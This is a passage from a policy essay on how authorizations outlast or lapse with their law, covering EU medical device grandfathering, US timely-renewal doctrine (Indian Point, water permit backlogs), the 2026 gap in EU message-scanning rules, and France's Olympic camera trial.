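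The last change, Regulation (EU) 2023/607, is the most important. The earlier date applies to the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, and to most implants in the next class down. The later date applies to the rest, including some implants such as sutures, staples, dental fillings and screws (Clinical Researcher, 2023). The regulation also removed the "sell-off" date, after which distributors would have had to stop selling legacy devices already in the supply chain. Diagnostic tests come under a separate regulation. The EU extended its deadlines in 2022 and 2024, and they now run from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029.

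The reason was a backlog at the notified bodies, of which 36 had been designated, according to Reed Tech. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications for certificates under the new regulation and had issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace, according to Portolano Cavallo (2023), the work would have lasted until December 2027, more than three years after the old certificates were due to end.

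The extension came with conditions. A legacy device must still meet the old directive and must not present an unacceptable risk. Its manufacturer had to have a quality management system under the new regulation and apply for a new certificate by 26 May 2024, then sign a contract with a notified body by 26 September 2024. According to BSI, one of the notified bodies, the extension ends for a device if the manufacturer withdraws the application or the notified body refuses the certificate. Manufacturers of legacy devices must already follow the new rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting incidents.

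The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that by 28 February 2026 the 52 notified bodies for devices had received 31,902 applications, issued 18,010 certificates and refused 989 applications. The difference between these totals is not an exact measure of the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and the application total includes withdrawn applications and requests to amend new certificates. Growth in the number of certificates has slowed. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that a survey by the notified bodies' association counted twice as many certificates at the end of 2024 as a year earlier, but only 45 percent more at the end of 2025.

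Refusals are rare, at about 3 percent of applications. That could mean most old devices meet the new rules. It could also mean companies do not submit the doubtful ones, and a study for the European Commission found that more than half of the EU's device companies had cut their product ranges.

### The change that ends the exemption

In the EU, a legacy device keeps its extra time only while the manufacturer makes no *significant change* to its design or intended purpose. This test allows for repairs, and official EU guidance from 2020 gives examples of changes that do and do not count as significant. The American test is much stricter, since any difference in the product can end the exemption.

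| Change | Does the product keep its exemption? |
|---|---|
| A device maker fixes a software bug or installs a security patch | Yes |
| A device maker narrows the purpose, for instance by dropping a group of patients | Yes |
| A device maker extends the purpose to new patients or a new disease | No |
| A device maker replaces a decision the user made with an automatic algorithm | No |
| A drug maker sells a pre-1938 medicine with its old formula and label | Yes |
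| A drug maker raises the strength or adds an emulsifier | No |

Suppose a company sells a drug pump certified in 2019. A nurse reads the patient's blood pressure and sets the dose. The company has since developed software that adjusts the dose automatically and could probably prevent some errors. It can fix a fault in the pump's clock and keep selling the pump until the end of 2028, but it needs a full certificate under the new regulation before it can sell pumps with the new software. The company could easily decide to leave the software out, and patients would then get the 2019 pump for several more years.

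ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023) criticized the deadline extension when it passed because it did nothing for new products or those with a significant change. Economists have raised the same concern about old power plants, and the EU's AI Act uses a similar test for significant changes to some systems already on the market.

The incentive to leave an old product unchanged is hard to remove, because a looser test for changes would let a manufacturer replace a device piece by piece without ever facing the new rules. Even a small change in a formula can be dangerous, as E-Ferol showed. The incentive is weaker in the EU, where the exemption is temporary and a company that must eventually get a new certificate gains less by leaving its device unchanged. It would be strongest under an exemption with no end date, like the American ones, but few American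 drugs ever qualified for those. Companies whose unapproved drugs the FDA merely tolerated had a milder form of this incentive, since the agency was more likely to act against unapproved formulas introduced after 2011.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) aims to reduce the cost of changing a certified device. It would divide changes into those a manufacturer can simply make, those it must report, and those that need approval first. The manufacturer and notified body could also agree in advance on a plan for future changes. These measures would help companies that already have new certificates. The proposal would also remove the five-year maximum on those certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews.

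### Shortages

Grandfathering leaves patients with products that have never met the current standard, and each postponement is unfair to companies that paid for new certificates on time. Defenders answer that losing a product can do more harm than keeping it. In 2023, EU legislators feared that hospitals would run out of devices that had worked safely for years, because nobody had time to examine the paperwork. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) records that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices did follow the start of the new rules.

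The argument for grandfathering is strongest when the delay is not the manufacturer's fault. A company that applied in 2022 had no control over the queue, but one that never applied had no such excuse. The 2023 regulation separates the two by requiring an application by May 2024, which is much more precise than the FDA's practice of waiting until it has time to act.

The American experience gives some support to both sides, and both can be right about the same drug in different years. Colchicine stayed on the market, but removing the cheap versions left one supplier and a price that some patients apparently could not pay. But HHS argued in 2021 that approval makes shortages less likely in the long run, because poor quality is one of the main causes of shortages and companies with approved drugs have invested in reliable manufacturing.

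Moving a deadline also doesn't fix whatever made companies miss it, and the Commission now calls the repeated extensions a short-term solution. Its proposal would go further for *orphan devices*, which treat or diagnose rare conditions. If an expert panel confirmed that a device qualified, its manufacturer could keep selling it under the old rules after 2027 or 2028, subject to conditions. MedTech Dive reports that some of these devices would not need a new assessment. The shortage argument is strongest for orphan devices, since a company that sells a few hundred a year may never earn back the cost of a certificate. But an exemption with no fixed end would also be the kind most likely to keep an old design in use.

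National governments generally support a special route for orphan devices, but by June 2026 they had not agreed on a common position on the proposal. The European Parliament aims to vote early in 2027, and must then agree on one text with the governments. The first deadline for legacy devices is 31 December 2027, so a manufacturer of a rare-disease implant may have to decide whether to pay for a new certificate before it knows whether it needs one.

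## Timely renewal: expired licences kept alive by a pending application

The EU let most legacy devices stay on sale past May 2024 only if their manufacturers had already applied for new certificates. American law has had a general rule of this kind, called *timely renewal*, since 1946. Under section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a licence does not expire on its end date if the holder applied for renewal in time and the agency has not yet decided. The law behind the licence stays in force throughout, unlike in the surveillance and export cases.

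Congress borrowed the rule from an Ohio licensing law of 1943. *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, a chapter of the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the Administrative Procedure Act, explains that a licence holder who has filed a proper application on time has done everything possible and "should not suffer" because the agency didn't get to it.

### What a licence holder has to show

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* protects a licence holder who has made "timely and sufficient application for a renewal or a new license". Each agency sets its own filing deadline. Under the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, most Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence holders must apply at least 30 days before their licence expires. Power reactor operators must apply at least five years before, and operators of separate spent fuel stores at least two years before.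 A reactor operator who applies only four years before expiry loses the automatic protection.

"Sufficient" means roughly that the application is complete. Otherwise a company could keep an expired licence in force for years by filing a one-page form. For water permits, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also requires that the delay in renewal not be the applicant's fault (FindLaw, *Continuation of expiring permits*).

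The licence must also cover "an activity of a continuing nature". In 1988 the Federal Communications Commission refused two companies more time to build microwave transmitting stations. Both finished building within two months and argued that section 558(c) had kept their construction permits alive. In *Miami Mds Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the D.C. Circuit disagreed because building a station is a single job with a deadline. A continuing activity is one that people normally carry on indefinitely under licences that agencies regularly renew, such as broadcasting.

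The protection ends when the agency makes its final decision, so a refusal ends the licence. New York's version of the rule gives a refused applicant more time, because under the New York State Senate's *Licenses* the old licence lasts until the last day for seeking review of the refusal.

A pending application could also outlast the agency's power to decide it. If the Road Camera Act were American and the toll company had applied for renewal in January 2027, the act would have expired a month later, before the regulator had decided the application. Section 558(c), read literally, would then keep the licence alive forever, because nobody could make the decision that ends it. A court would probably find a way around that result, though there is none in the wording of the provision.

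### A 180-day permit that lasted two years

The Supreme Court considered in *Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp. v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad Co.* (1957) whether timely renewal applies to a permit that Congress meant to be short. The Interstate Commerce Commission could let a shipping line start an urgently needed service without a hearing, but only for up to 180 days in total. Pan-Atlantic got such a permit on 18 May 1955, thirteen days after applying for a permanent one. When the 180 days ran out, the Commission had not yet ruled on the permanent application, so it let the service continue until it ruled, and seven railroads sued.

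The majority sided with the Commission. It saw no reason to make a company close a continuing business only to start it again after the hearing. The Commission had told the justices that a full application, with court review, almost always took longer than 180 days.

Justice Burton dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought Congress had set the limit partly to push the Commission to decide within 180 days, and that the ruling made the limit meaningless. He added that a normal licence holder has already been through a hearing at which rivals could object, whereas Pan-Atlantic's rivals had not been given that chance. By then the temporary service had been running for more than two years.

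Burton explained the purpose of a 180-day limit better, but the majority's reading is the law. Under section 559, a later statute overrides these provisions only if it does so expressly. If Congress created a strict one-year federal licence, for an AI model or anything else, without mentioning section 558(c), that licence could run for several years.

### Indian Point

Indian Point is a nuclear plant on the Hudson River, north of New York City. Its owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to run Units 2 and 3 for another 20 years, as the NRC (2018) recounted when it finally renewed the licences. Unit 2's 40-year licence was due to expire at midnight on 28 September 2013, so Entergy applied about 17 months before the filing deadline, which fell five years before expiry.

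The NRC's reviews went reasonably quickly at first. Daily Voice, a local news site, dates the safety evaluation to November 2009 and the environmental impact statement to December 2010, nearly three years before the licence was due to expire. But New York State opposed the renewal, and in 2012 a federal court threw out the Waste Confidence rule, the NRC's general findings on storing spent fuel. NRC staff told Entergy on a call that because of this they could not renew Unit 2's licence before it expired. In its summary of the call, the NRC wrote that it expected the reactor to run for "one year or more" without a renewed licence.

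Indian Point Unit 2 ran for almost five years on timely renewal after its original licence expired. Unit 3's licence expired on 12 December 2015, and it also kept running on timely renewal. Entergy, New York State and an environmental group reached an agreement in January 2017, and the NRC renewed both licences on 17 September 2018, more than eleven years after the application. The new licences ran only to April 2024 for Unit 2 and April 2025 for Unit 3, and Entergy closed the reactors in 2020 and 2021 respectively. Unit 2 therefore ran about three times as long on timely renewal as on its renewed licence.

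The old licence remained binding during the wait, but it had been written for a younger plant. Renewal would have brought new programmes for checking and replacing ageing parts, and section 558(c) does not require an applicant to start these early. Entergy agreed to do so anyway. In May 2013 it made two commitments, which an NRC letter lists:

1. By August it would confirm that it had done everything that a renewed licence would have required before the extra years began.
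2. It would write the ageing programmes into the plant's safety analysis report, one of the documents that define what the licence allows. Its deadline for this was 28 September, according to the NRC's notes of an earlier call.

Inspectors reviewed 30 of the renewal commitments that year. The NRC reported no violations but held eleven commitments for another look in September. Unit 3 went through the same process in 2015, and World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Indian Point 3 operation* reports that Entergy finished its commitments by the end of that September. Conditions at Indian Point therefore changed while renewal was pending, because the NRC insisted on it and Entergy badly wanted a renewal.

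The NRC's rule treats a licence with a timely renewal application pending as unexpired, so Indian Point Unit 2's licence had not legally expired. Westfair Online, a business publication, nevertheless reported that this was the first time in the NRC's history that a nuclear plant's licence had expired. The nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, emailed a journalist to correct the same claim and published the email as *No, Indian Point Unit 2's License Has Not Expired* (2013). EPA's rule, which rests on the same sentence in section 558(c), describes the conditions of an "expired permit" as continuing in force, but the practical effect is the same.

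### Eight years from a five-year permit

Indian Point was an unusual case, but timely renewal is routine for factories and sewage works that discharge into American rivers. The Clean Water Act requires them to have a permit from EPA or an authorized state, which lasts at most five years. The holder of an individual permit must apply for a new one at least 180 days before the old one expires. If the holder does so and the agency hasn't decided by the expiry date, the old permit is *administratively continued* (EPA's *NPDES Program Management and Oversight*). EPA can enforce a continued permit like any other. State-issued permits continue only if state law allows it; otherwise, the facility has no permit once the old one expires.

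A permit effectively lasts for its stated term plus however long the renewal review runs past the end date. If a factory applies on the last day of a five-year permit and the review takes three years, the permit lasts eight years. Filing 180 days early reduces that to about seven and a half. The new permit then gets its own five-year term, so an agency that always finishes three years late issues three permits in 24 years, when about five would be expected under the statute.

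In such an agency, a permit spends three of every eight years past its expiry date, so about 37 percent of permits are out of date at any moment. EPA would report a backlog of about 31 percent, because it counts a permit as backlogged only once it is 180 days past that date. The actual figures are similar, according to EPA's *FY 2024 End of Year NPDES Individual State-Issued Existing Permit Backlog* (2024), a matching table of its own permits (EPA, 2024), and its *FY 2025 End of Year NPDES State-Issued General Permit Covered Facility Backlog* (2025). A general permit is a single document that covers many similar sites.

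| Type of permit | Date | Backlogged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, issued by states | 1 October 2024 | 9,369 | 42,608 | 22% |
| Individual, issued by EPA | 1 October 2024 | 252 | 764 | 33% |
| Sites under states' general permits | 1 October 2025 | 47,467 | 175,645 | 27% |

If every permit overran equally, EPA's 33 percent backlog would mean a delay of a little over three years and an effective term of just over eight, and the states' 22 percent would mean a delay of about two years. Actual delays are very uneven. Indiana had 10 of its 1,132 individual permits in the backlog, while Wisconsin had 982 of 1,217. Backlogs vary even more for general permits, because one late permit can put thousands of sites past their expiry date. California had 99 percent of its sites in the backlog, and Ohio had one of 28,696.

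Of Oregon's 310 individual permits in December 2025, only 137 were current, and 46 had expired at least 15 years earlier. The oldest belongs to TDY Industries, which runs an industrial plant in Albany. By October 2025 the state had kept it in force for 32 years past its expiry, so a permit limited by law to five years had lasted up to 37. Oregon DEQ's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), from the state's environmental agency, warns that continued permits may not reflect updated standards or newer limits on how much pollution a river can take.

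### Shut out by a permit that will not end

Timely renewal protects only existing licence holders. EPA's 2021 general permit for stormwater from industrial sites expired on 28 February 2026, before EPA had finished the replacement. Sites already covered kept their coverage automatically. A factory that opened in March could not get coverage under the permit, because EPA had no power to add new sites after it expired. Section 404 of the FISA Amendments Act leaves a similar question open for companies that receive their first surveillance directive after the surveillance authority lapses.

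EPA offered new sites enforcement discretion instead. It would not pursue them for operating without a permit if they followed the 2021 permit's requirements and notified EPA before they began discharging. But they still had no permit, and private citizens can also sue under the Clean Water Act. The offer excluded sites that had been discharging before the deadline without ever getting coverage.

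Even sites with coverage could no longer update their filed details online. EPA switched off that function and told them to keep a record of any changes on site.

### Who has a reason to hurry?

The case for timely renewal is strong where stopping would hurt people who did nothing wrong. Indian Point, for example, supplied about 25 percent of the electricity in New York City and Westchester County, according to Westfair Online. A city also cannot stop producing sewage while it waits for a state agency that has too few permit writers. If such permits ended on their expiry dates, agencies would probably approve renewals at the last minute with little review, or promise not to enforce.

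Burton worried that an agency with no deadline has no reason to finish, and the Oregon report supports this to some extent. The agency lists reasons why 60 permits it had planned to issue in 2025 were delayed. Eight of them waited because staff were busy with new applications, half of these for data centres and half for a hydroelectric facility. A new project can't start without its permit, so its owners will press for one, while a town with a continued permit loses little by waiting. But the agency also lists workload, untrained staff and a cyber-attack, which stricter expiry dates would not have fixed.

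The permit holder may not want a decision either. A company whose old limits are looser than the new ones would be can legally benefit from every year of delay, so any complaint has to come from outsiders. In a November 2018 court settlement, Oregon agreed to reduce the share of permits continued for five years or more to below 10 percent by 2028. It has cut the backlog by more than 30 percent since 2020, but that share was still 44 percent in December 2025.

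Section 558(c) requires agencies to decide "within a reasonable time". An early draft would have treated an application as granted unless the agency decided it or scheduled a hearing within 60 days. Congress dropped this provision, which was probably wise for nuclear reactors, since an agency's delay would have given the applicant a whole new licence.

A firm deadline on the agency is the more direct remedy. An executive order now requires the NRC to finish licensing actions within 12 months, and the NRC has proposed faster hearings to meet that deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). The NRC recently renewed the Robinson plant's licence in under a year, its fastest renewal ever, compared with eleven years for Indian Point. However, the new timetable would give opponents much less time to make a case.

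The other approach is to review less often. The NRC has proposed doubling reactor renewals from 20 years to 40 (American Nuclear Society, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*). The PERMIT Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would raise the maximum water permit term from five years to ten (Beveridge & Diamond, *House Approves Sweeping Clean Water Act Reforms*). Agencies would have about half as many renewals to process, so the backlog would presumably shrink. But licence and permit conditions would go longer without review even when renewals were on time, and a ten-year permit with a three-year overrun would last thirteen years.

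## Continuing with no legal basis: message scanning in the EU and other lapses

Oregon's oldest water permit is more than 30 years past its end date, but its holder can still name the rule that keeps it alive. For 118 days in 2026, four large technology companies could not do that. An EU exemption had let messaging services search private messages for child sexual abuse material. It expired on 3 April with no transition provision, and the next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would carry on. A new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July and lasts until 3 April 2028. (Subtracting the dates gives 119 days, but the old exemption still covered 3 April itself.)

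### An exemption without licences

The 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications in the EU. Article 5(1) bans the interception or surveillance of messages unless the users consent or a national law allows it, for example to investigate crime. Article 6(1) restricts what providers may do with traffic data, such as the record of who contacted whom and when.

For years the directive did not cover webmail or messaging apps, so companies that scanned users' messages had to comply only with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 21 December 2020 a new telecoms code brought these services under the directive, which put the legality of the scanning in doubt. The EU responded with a temporary exemption that took effect on 2 August 2021.

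Much of the scanning relies on *hashes*, digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Software computes the fingerprint of each picture a user sends and checks it against a database. Some companies also use AI classifiers to find new images or to detect signs of an adult grooming a child in a conversation. Microsoft alone scanned more than 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023, according to Datenschutzkonferenz's *DSK appelliert an die Gesetzgebungsorgane der Europäischen Union* (2026), a resolution of Germany's data protection authorities.

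Under the exemption, Articles 5(1) and 6(1) did not apply to providers that met its conditions. Nobody issued licences, so there was no separate authorization between the mandate and the deployed systems. A savings clause like the one that keeps Section 702 surveillance lawful would have had nothing to preserve. Legislators could have added a wind-down period with a fixed end, as Congress did for the telephone-records programme, but they did not.

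### How it ended and came back

Parliament and the national governments had already extended the exemption once, in 2024. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026), a letter from a network of digital rights groups, cites Parliament's position that after this extension the exemption "shall elapse permanently". In December 2025 the Commission proposed two more years. On 11 March 2026 Parliament voted for a shorter extension, to August 2027, with a narrower scope, according to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires*. The governments wanted to keep the existing scope until 2028. Talks failed, and on 26 March Parliament voted the extension down.

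The governments then sent the proposal back for a second reading, at which a text passes unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes, rejects it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). The 112 members who did not vote therefore helped to restore the exemption, which had ended after a failure to agree in March. Parliament did add wording that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and the governments approved the result on 23 July.

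### Was the scanning illegal?

According to heise online's *Chat control*, a Commission spokesperson said that without a legal basis companies "are no longer permitted to proactively detect" abuse in private communications. But Manaud's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily* reports that when journalists asked about the four companies' plan on 7 April, the Commission refused to comment on whether it was legal. The Commission said only that child protection should not depend on "autonomous business decisions by companies".

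The companies' supporters read the law differently. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets abuse images removed from the internet, argues in *EU Failure on Child Safety* that detection is "not explicitly prohibited" without the exemption. An industry source told Politico that the law had become "cloudy", which did not necessarily make the scanning illegal.

Article 5(1) of the directive bans interception for any purpose, so it covers scanning for abuse images even though, as the foundation rightly says, the directive does not specifically forbid it. The IWF concedes on the same page that services are generally not allowed to scan the content of private communications. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also took this view in the preamble to their new regulation, *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), where they wrote that providers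 cannot rely on the GDPR alone if no national law allows the scanning. A preamble written after the event does not bind a court, but the governments had given the same warning before the first gap in 2020.

That leaves the directive's own two exceptions, national law and consent. National laws could have made the scanning legal in some countries, but Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate member of the European Parliament, knew of none in her own country and complained to its telecoms regulator. In the complaint, *Stížnost týkající se nedodržování Směrnice o soukromí a elektronických komunikacích*, she adds that EU judges would require any national exception to target specific suspects, run for a limited time and allow for court review, which blanket scanning does not do. Consent is also hard to rely on, because a message has at least two parties, and somebody who writes to a Gmail address from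 another provider has presumably never agreed to Google's terms.

Even if the directive allowed the scanning, a company would still need a legal ground under the GDPR. Gregorová's complaint lists the grounds the companies have claimed and her objection to each.

| GDPR ground | Who has relied on it | Her objection |
|---|---|---|
| A task in the public interest | Meta, Microsoft | EU or national law must assign the task, and none does |
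| The company's legitimate interests | Google, Meta, Snap | Users' rights can outweigh them, and the EU's top court held that informing the police cannot in principle be one |
| Somebody's vital interests | Google, Meta | The court reads this ground very narrowly, and these are commercial services |

Gregorová campaigns against the scanning, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on privacy, had similar doubts. EDPS (2026) listed "the lack of a clear legal basis" for processing personal data among the main shortcomings of the old exemption. The companies needed both the exemption and a GDPR ground, so some of the scanning may have been unlawful even before April. On 3 April they lost the exemption, the stronger of the two.

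The Digital Services Act requires companies to deal with illegal content they know about but imposes no general duty to search for it. This makes the conflict less severe than it sounds in IWF's press summary, *‘Irresponsible failure’: Google, Meta, Snap and Microsoft slam EU*, which describes a trap in which scanning is illegal but companies remain liable for illegal content under the act.

Many lawyers settled on the term "gray area", which Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning for child abuse*, and Dreyer (2026), in *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control*, both used during the gap. The term fits the companies' risk of a penalty better than the legality of the scanning, because the text of the law probably made scanning unlawful in every country without its own exception.

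### What the regulators did

The joint statement, Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, promised "voluntary action" on the companies' messaging services but did not call it "scanning". EFF, an American digital rights group, thought it was not entirely clear what this covered. By July, however, Dreyer, a media law scholar in Hamburg, wrote that most platforms had kept scanning since April.

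The German authorities published their resolution two weeks into the gap. They called the scanning disproportionate and asked legislators to abandon it for good, but did not threaten the companies still doing it. In her complaint, Gregorová asked the Czech regulator what steps it would take. Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate member of the European Parliament, reports in *EU governments adopt return of Chat Control 1.0* that a survivor of child abuse is suing Meta over its scanning. There is no sign that any regulator fined one of the four companies or ordered it to stop.

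European regulators used a looser kind of enforcement discretion than the American agencies did. The FDA published a policy setting out what companies had to do to avoid enforcement over COVID-19 devices, and EPA did the same for new factories that could not get a stormwater permit. European regulators published no conditions, so companies could only guess how long the regulators would hold off.

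The silence also left users less protected. Companies using the exemption had to meet certain conditions, including limits on how long they could keep flagged messages and a duty to publish an annual report with error rates. These safeguards ended with the exemption. The GDPR still applied, but anyone who believed the scanning would continue anyway had reason to want the safeguards back. A regulator could have announced that it would take no action for now against companies that kept to the old conditions. Understandably, none did, since that would have meant publicly promising not to enforce a fundamental right.

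### The new regulation does not reach back

Legislators could have covered the gap retroactively, as the US Congress did for export controls in 2000, when it changed the expiry date of a lapsed act and so removed a six-year gap. The EU's new regulation has no retroactive clause. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published it on 28 July, and it took effect three days later. Its preamble states that the old exemption "has expired". According to the preamble, companies may not scan merely because they did so before the directive covered them.

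The directive itself never lapsed. A user whose messages a company scanned in May could still complain or sue, subject to the usual time limits.

The regulation does make things easier for technology already in use. A provider must normally assess the privacy risks of each tool and consult its data protection authority before relying on the exemption. Under Article 3(2), a provider that was using a tool before 31 July but hadn't finished the consultation gets eight months' grace, until the end of March 2027, if it started the consultation within a month and cooperates. This short form of grandfathering doesn't depend on whether the earlier use was lawful, so companies that carried on scanning after April qualify as well as those that stopped.

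Providers also have to meet extra requirements for "new technology", which means technology that no provider had used in the EU before 31 July. Oddly, an image classifier launched in June, when nothing permitted it, would count as existing technology and avoid those requirements. The drafters probably just wanted a simple cut-off date.

### What the 58 percent shows

Companies had faced the same choice in December 2020. The governments had warned in October that providers would be unable to continue without a new law, according to IOL's *Facebook shuts down some child abuse detection tools after EU rules*. Facebook stopped scanning, but Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo continued, and IWF (2020) applauded those five for doing so.

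Facebook's caution drew criticism. Two days into the gap, Renew Europe, a group in the European Parliament, urged the company to resume scanning even though Parliament had not yet passed the exemption. Its statement, *Renew calls on Facebook to resume fight against child sexual abuse online* (2020), condemned Facebook's decision to stop as "incomprehensible" and said the company knew full well it did not risk sanctions.

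Within 18 weeks of the earlier lapse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of abuse material, was receiving 58 percent fewer reports about accounts in the EU. Campaigners for the exemption often cite this drop. *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), a briefing the law firm Freshfields wrote the day before the 2026 lapse, uses the figure to warn of a repeat.

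A change in how much abuse took place is very unlikely to explain such a large fall. The fall also shows up in the EU's share of all reports to NCMEC, which went from almost 5 percent in 2020 to under 2 percent in 2021, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*. A 58 percent fall would cut a 5 percent share to about 2 percent during the gap, and if reports had fully recovered in August, the share for the whole year should have been a little over 3 percent. So the fall got worse after the first 18 weeks, the recovery was slow, or reports from the rest of the world grew faster.

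The figure is much weaker evidence about legal gaps in general. Several large companies kept scanning in 2020, so most of the drop probably came from Facebook's decision to stop. The figure measures the effect of one very large reporter stopping, and in April 2026 Facebook's parent company promised to continue scanning.

The 58 percent fall is also in reports, not in children found or offenders caught. Breyer cites German federal police figures showing that 52 percent of the reports they receive are not criminally relevant, and an estimate that 99 percent of Meta's reports concern material already known. Known images still matter to the people in them, and can lead police to someone who is abusing a child now. But the fall in reports need not mean an equal fall in useful leads.

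Less was also at stake in 2026 than in 2020. According to Commission figures that Breyer quotes, private messages produced 36 percent of reports in 2024, and most of the rest came from public posts and cloud storage, which companies could search without the exemption. He also says that reports from American companies have fallen 50 percent since 2022 because of encryption. Even if every company had stopped scanning messages in April, reports would probably have fallen by closer to a third than 58 percent.

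Nobody seems to have published a matching count for April to July 2026. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported Europol's warning, but that was a forecast made before the lapse. After the exemption returned, the IWF was still using the 2020 figure to argue against another gap. A small fall in 2026 would fit the four companies' promise and weaken the claim that the lapse had left children unprotected.

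### France's Olympic cameras

France let the legal basis for another surveillance system run out in 2025. A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics allowed police and transport operators to trial software on live footage from cameras and drones at large events until 31 March 2025. The software looked for things like abandoned objects, crowd surges and fires, and the law ruled out facial recognition.

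The government tried to prolong the trial until March 2027 through a bill on transport security, which Parliament passed that spring. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck out the extension because it had no link to the bill as first introduced. The Council did not rule on whether the cameras were acceptable. The trial had ended more than three weeks earlier. The government tried again with a bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which Parliament passed in early 2026 with an extension to the end of 2027, so the gap lasted most of a year.

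Unlike the EU exemption, the French law required users of the software to get official authorization. A prefect, the state's representative in each department, had to sign a written order for each use, for no more than a month at a time. From April 2025 prefects had no power to sign these orders. French operators did not publicly promise to continue, as the four technology companies did, and a police force that wanted to continue would have needed an official to sign an unlawful order.

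That does not prove that every installation stopped. The software analyses footage from ordinary cameras, which stayed on lawfully throughout, so a passer-by could not have told whether it was still running. French towns have also used such software with no special law. In January 2025 an administrative court in Grenoble ruled against one of them, Moirans, after the campaign group La Quadrature du Net challenged its use of the software.

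### Changing only the purpose

In the EU, the regulators' restraint only partly explains why the scanning continued. It was also hard for outsiders to act. The companies had announced their plan, so regulators knew about it, but Dreyer notes that users can hardly notice the scanning. A person can sue more easily with evidence that a company searched their own messages, and usually only people whose messages are flagged find out. For example, PPC Land recounts that Google once reported two American fathers to the police over photos of their sons that they had taken for a doctor.

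Public sympathy mattered more. In spring 2026, 247 children's organisations condemned the lapse, and few politicians wanted to be responsible for stopping a search for abused children. Companies that kept scanning risked a fine that might never come, but they could expect the kind of criticism Facebook got in 2020 if they stopped.

To see how much this sympathy mattered, suppose that on 4 April the same four companies had announced that they would scan the same messages, with the same software, for pirated films. The two cases would have been identical under Article 5(1), because it bans interception for any purpose and the one purpose with an EU exemption had just lost it. Purpose does matter under the GDPR, where protecting a child weighs more than protecting a film studio's income. But a favourable result under the GDPR does not excuse a company's breach of the directive.

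The companies would almost certainly not have made that announcement. If they had, the Commission would very likely have commented, and regulators would probably have opened cases within weeks. Scanning for terrorist recruitment would fall in between. Many people would support it, but the companies' lawyers would probably have told them to wait for a law. The directive does not distinguish among these purposes, so popularity decided which one regulators would tolerate during the gap.

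Support also varied among the kinds of scanning that companies already did. In July, members of the European Parliament voted 345 to 237 in favour of a proposal to forbid scanning for unknown abuse images, and 346 to 254 in favour of one to forbid scanning for grooming, which can involve analysing the text of conversations. Both proposals fell short of the 360 votes they needed. Matching known images had broader support, and a regulator could have tolerated only that method during the gap, but it would have had to say so publicly.

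## The case for and against letting authorizations outlast their law

Popularity is a poor way to decide which activities may continue after their law expires. Legislators can instead decide in advance whether to write in a tail, a period during which authorizations outlast the law. Lawyers and economists have argued about that choice for decades. The main argument for a tail is that people relied on their authorizations, and the main argument against it is that it lets legislators put off reconsidering the law. Critics of grandfathering add that exemptions reward whoever got there first, and a long tail does the same.

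### Reliance

The argument from reliance has three premises.

1. Holders spent money because they had a valid permission, and an abrupt end wastes that money.
2. An abrupt end also hurts people who never held a permission, such as patients and electricity customers.
3. A law often lapses because legislators could not agree, so a lapse does not show that they wanted the activity to stop.

Economists have attacked the first premise hardest. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is much like any other uncertainty, which society normally leaves to the market. A café owner bears the risk that a rival will open across the street, and nobody compensates her if it happens. The objection seems to apply easily to a sunset clause, because the statute gives the end date. When the toll company got its two-year licence in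 December 2026, it was public that the Road Camera Act would end in February. If the company bought forty cameras anyway, it was betting on a renewal or a generous court. Companies that expect the state to cover such losses will buy too many cameras.

But the company knew only the date and had to guess whether legislators would renew the act. It probably could not insure against a wrong guess either. Shavell's *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014) found that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because a new law causes losses to many people at once. He concluded that legislators should generally soften changes, for instance by setting a new standard somewhat below the otherwise efficient level. Earlier, in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), he had agreed with Kaplow's side that private insurance made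 this kind of relief unnecessary.

Softening a change in the law doesn't require honouring every licence until it expires. Shavell also rejects a common version of the reliance argument, that companies will be afraid to invest if the rules might tighten. A company that meets a regulatory standard doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so too many companies already enter harmful businesses, and a little fear of tighter rules does no damage. The reliance argument still holds in a narrower form for equipment, because scrapping a machine that still works can be wasteful even if its owner saw the change coming.

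The second premise is harder to dismiss, since a transplant patient never had a chance to account for the risk that the authorization would end. The natural objection is that such patients need time to adjust rather than a permanent authorization. A hospital with 180 days' notice can switch to another test, and ending the authorization then does little harm.

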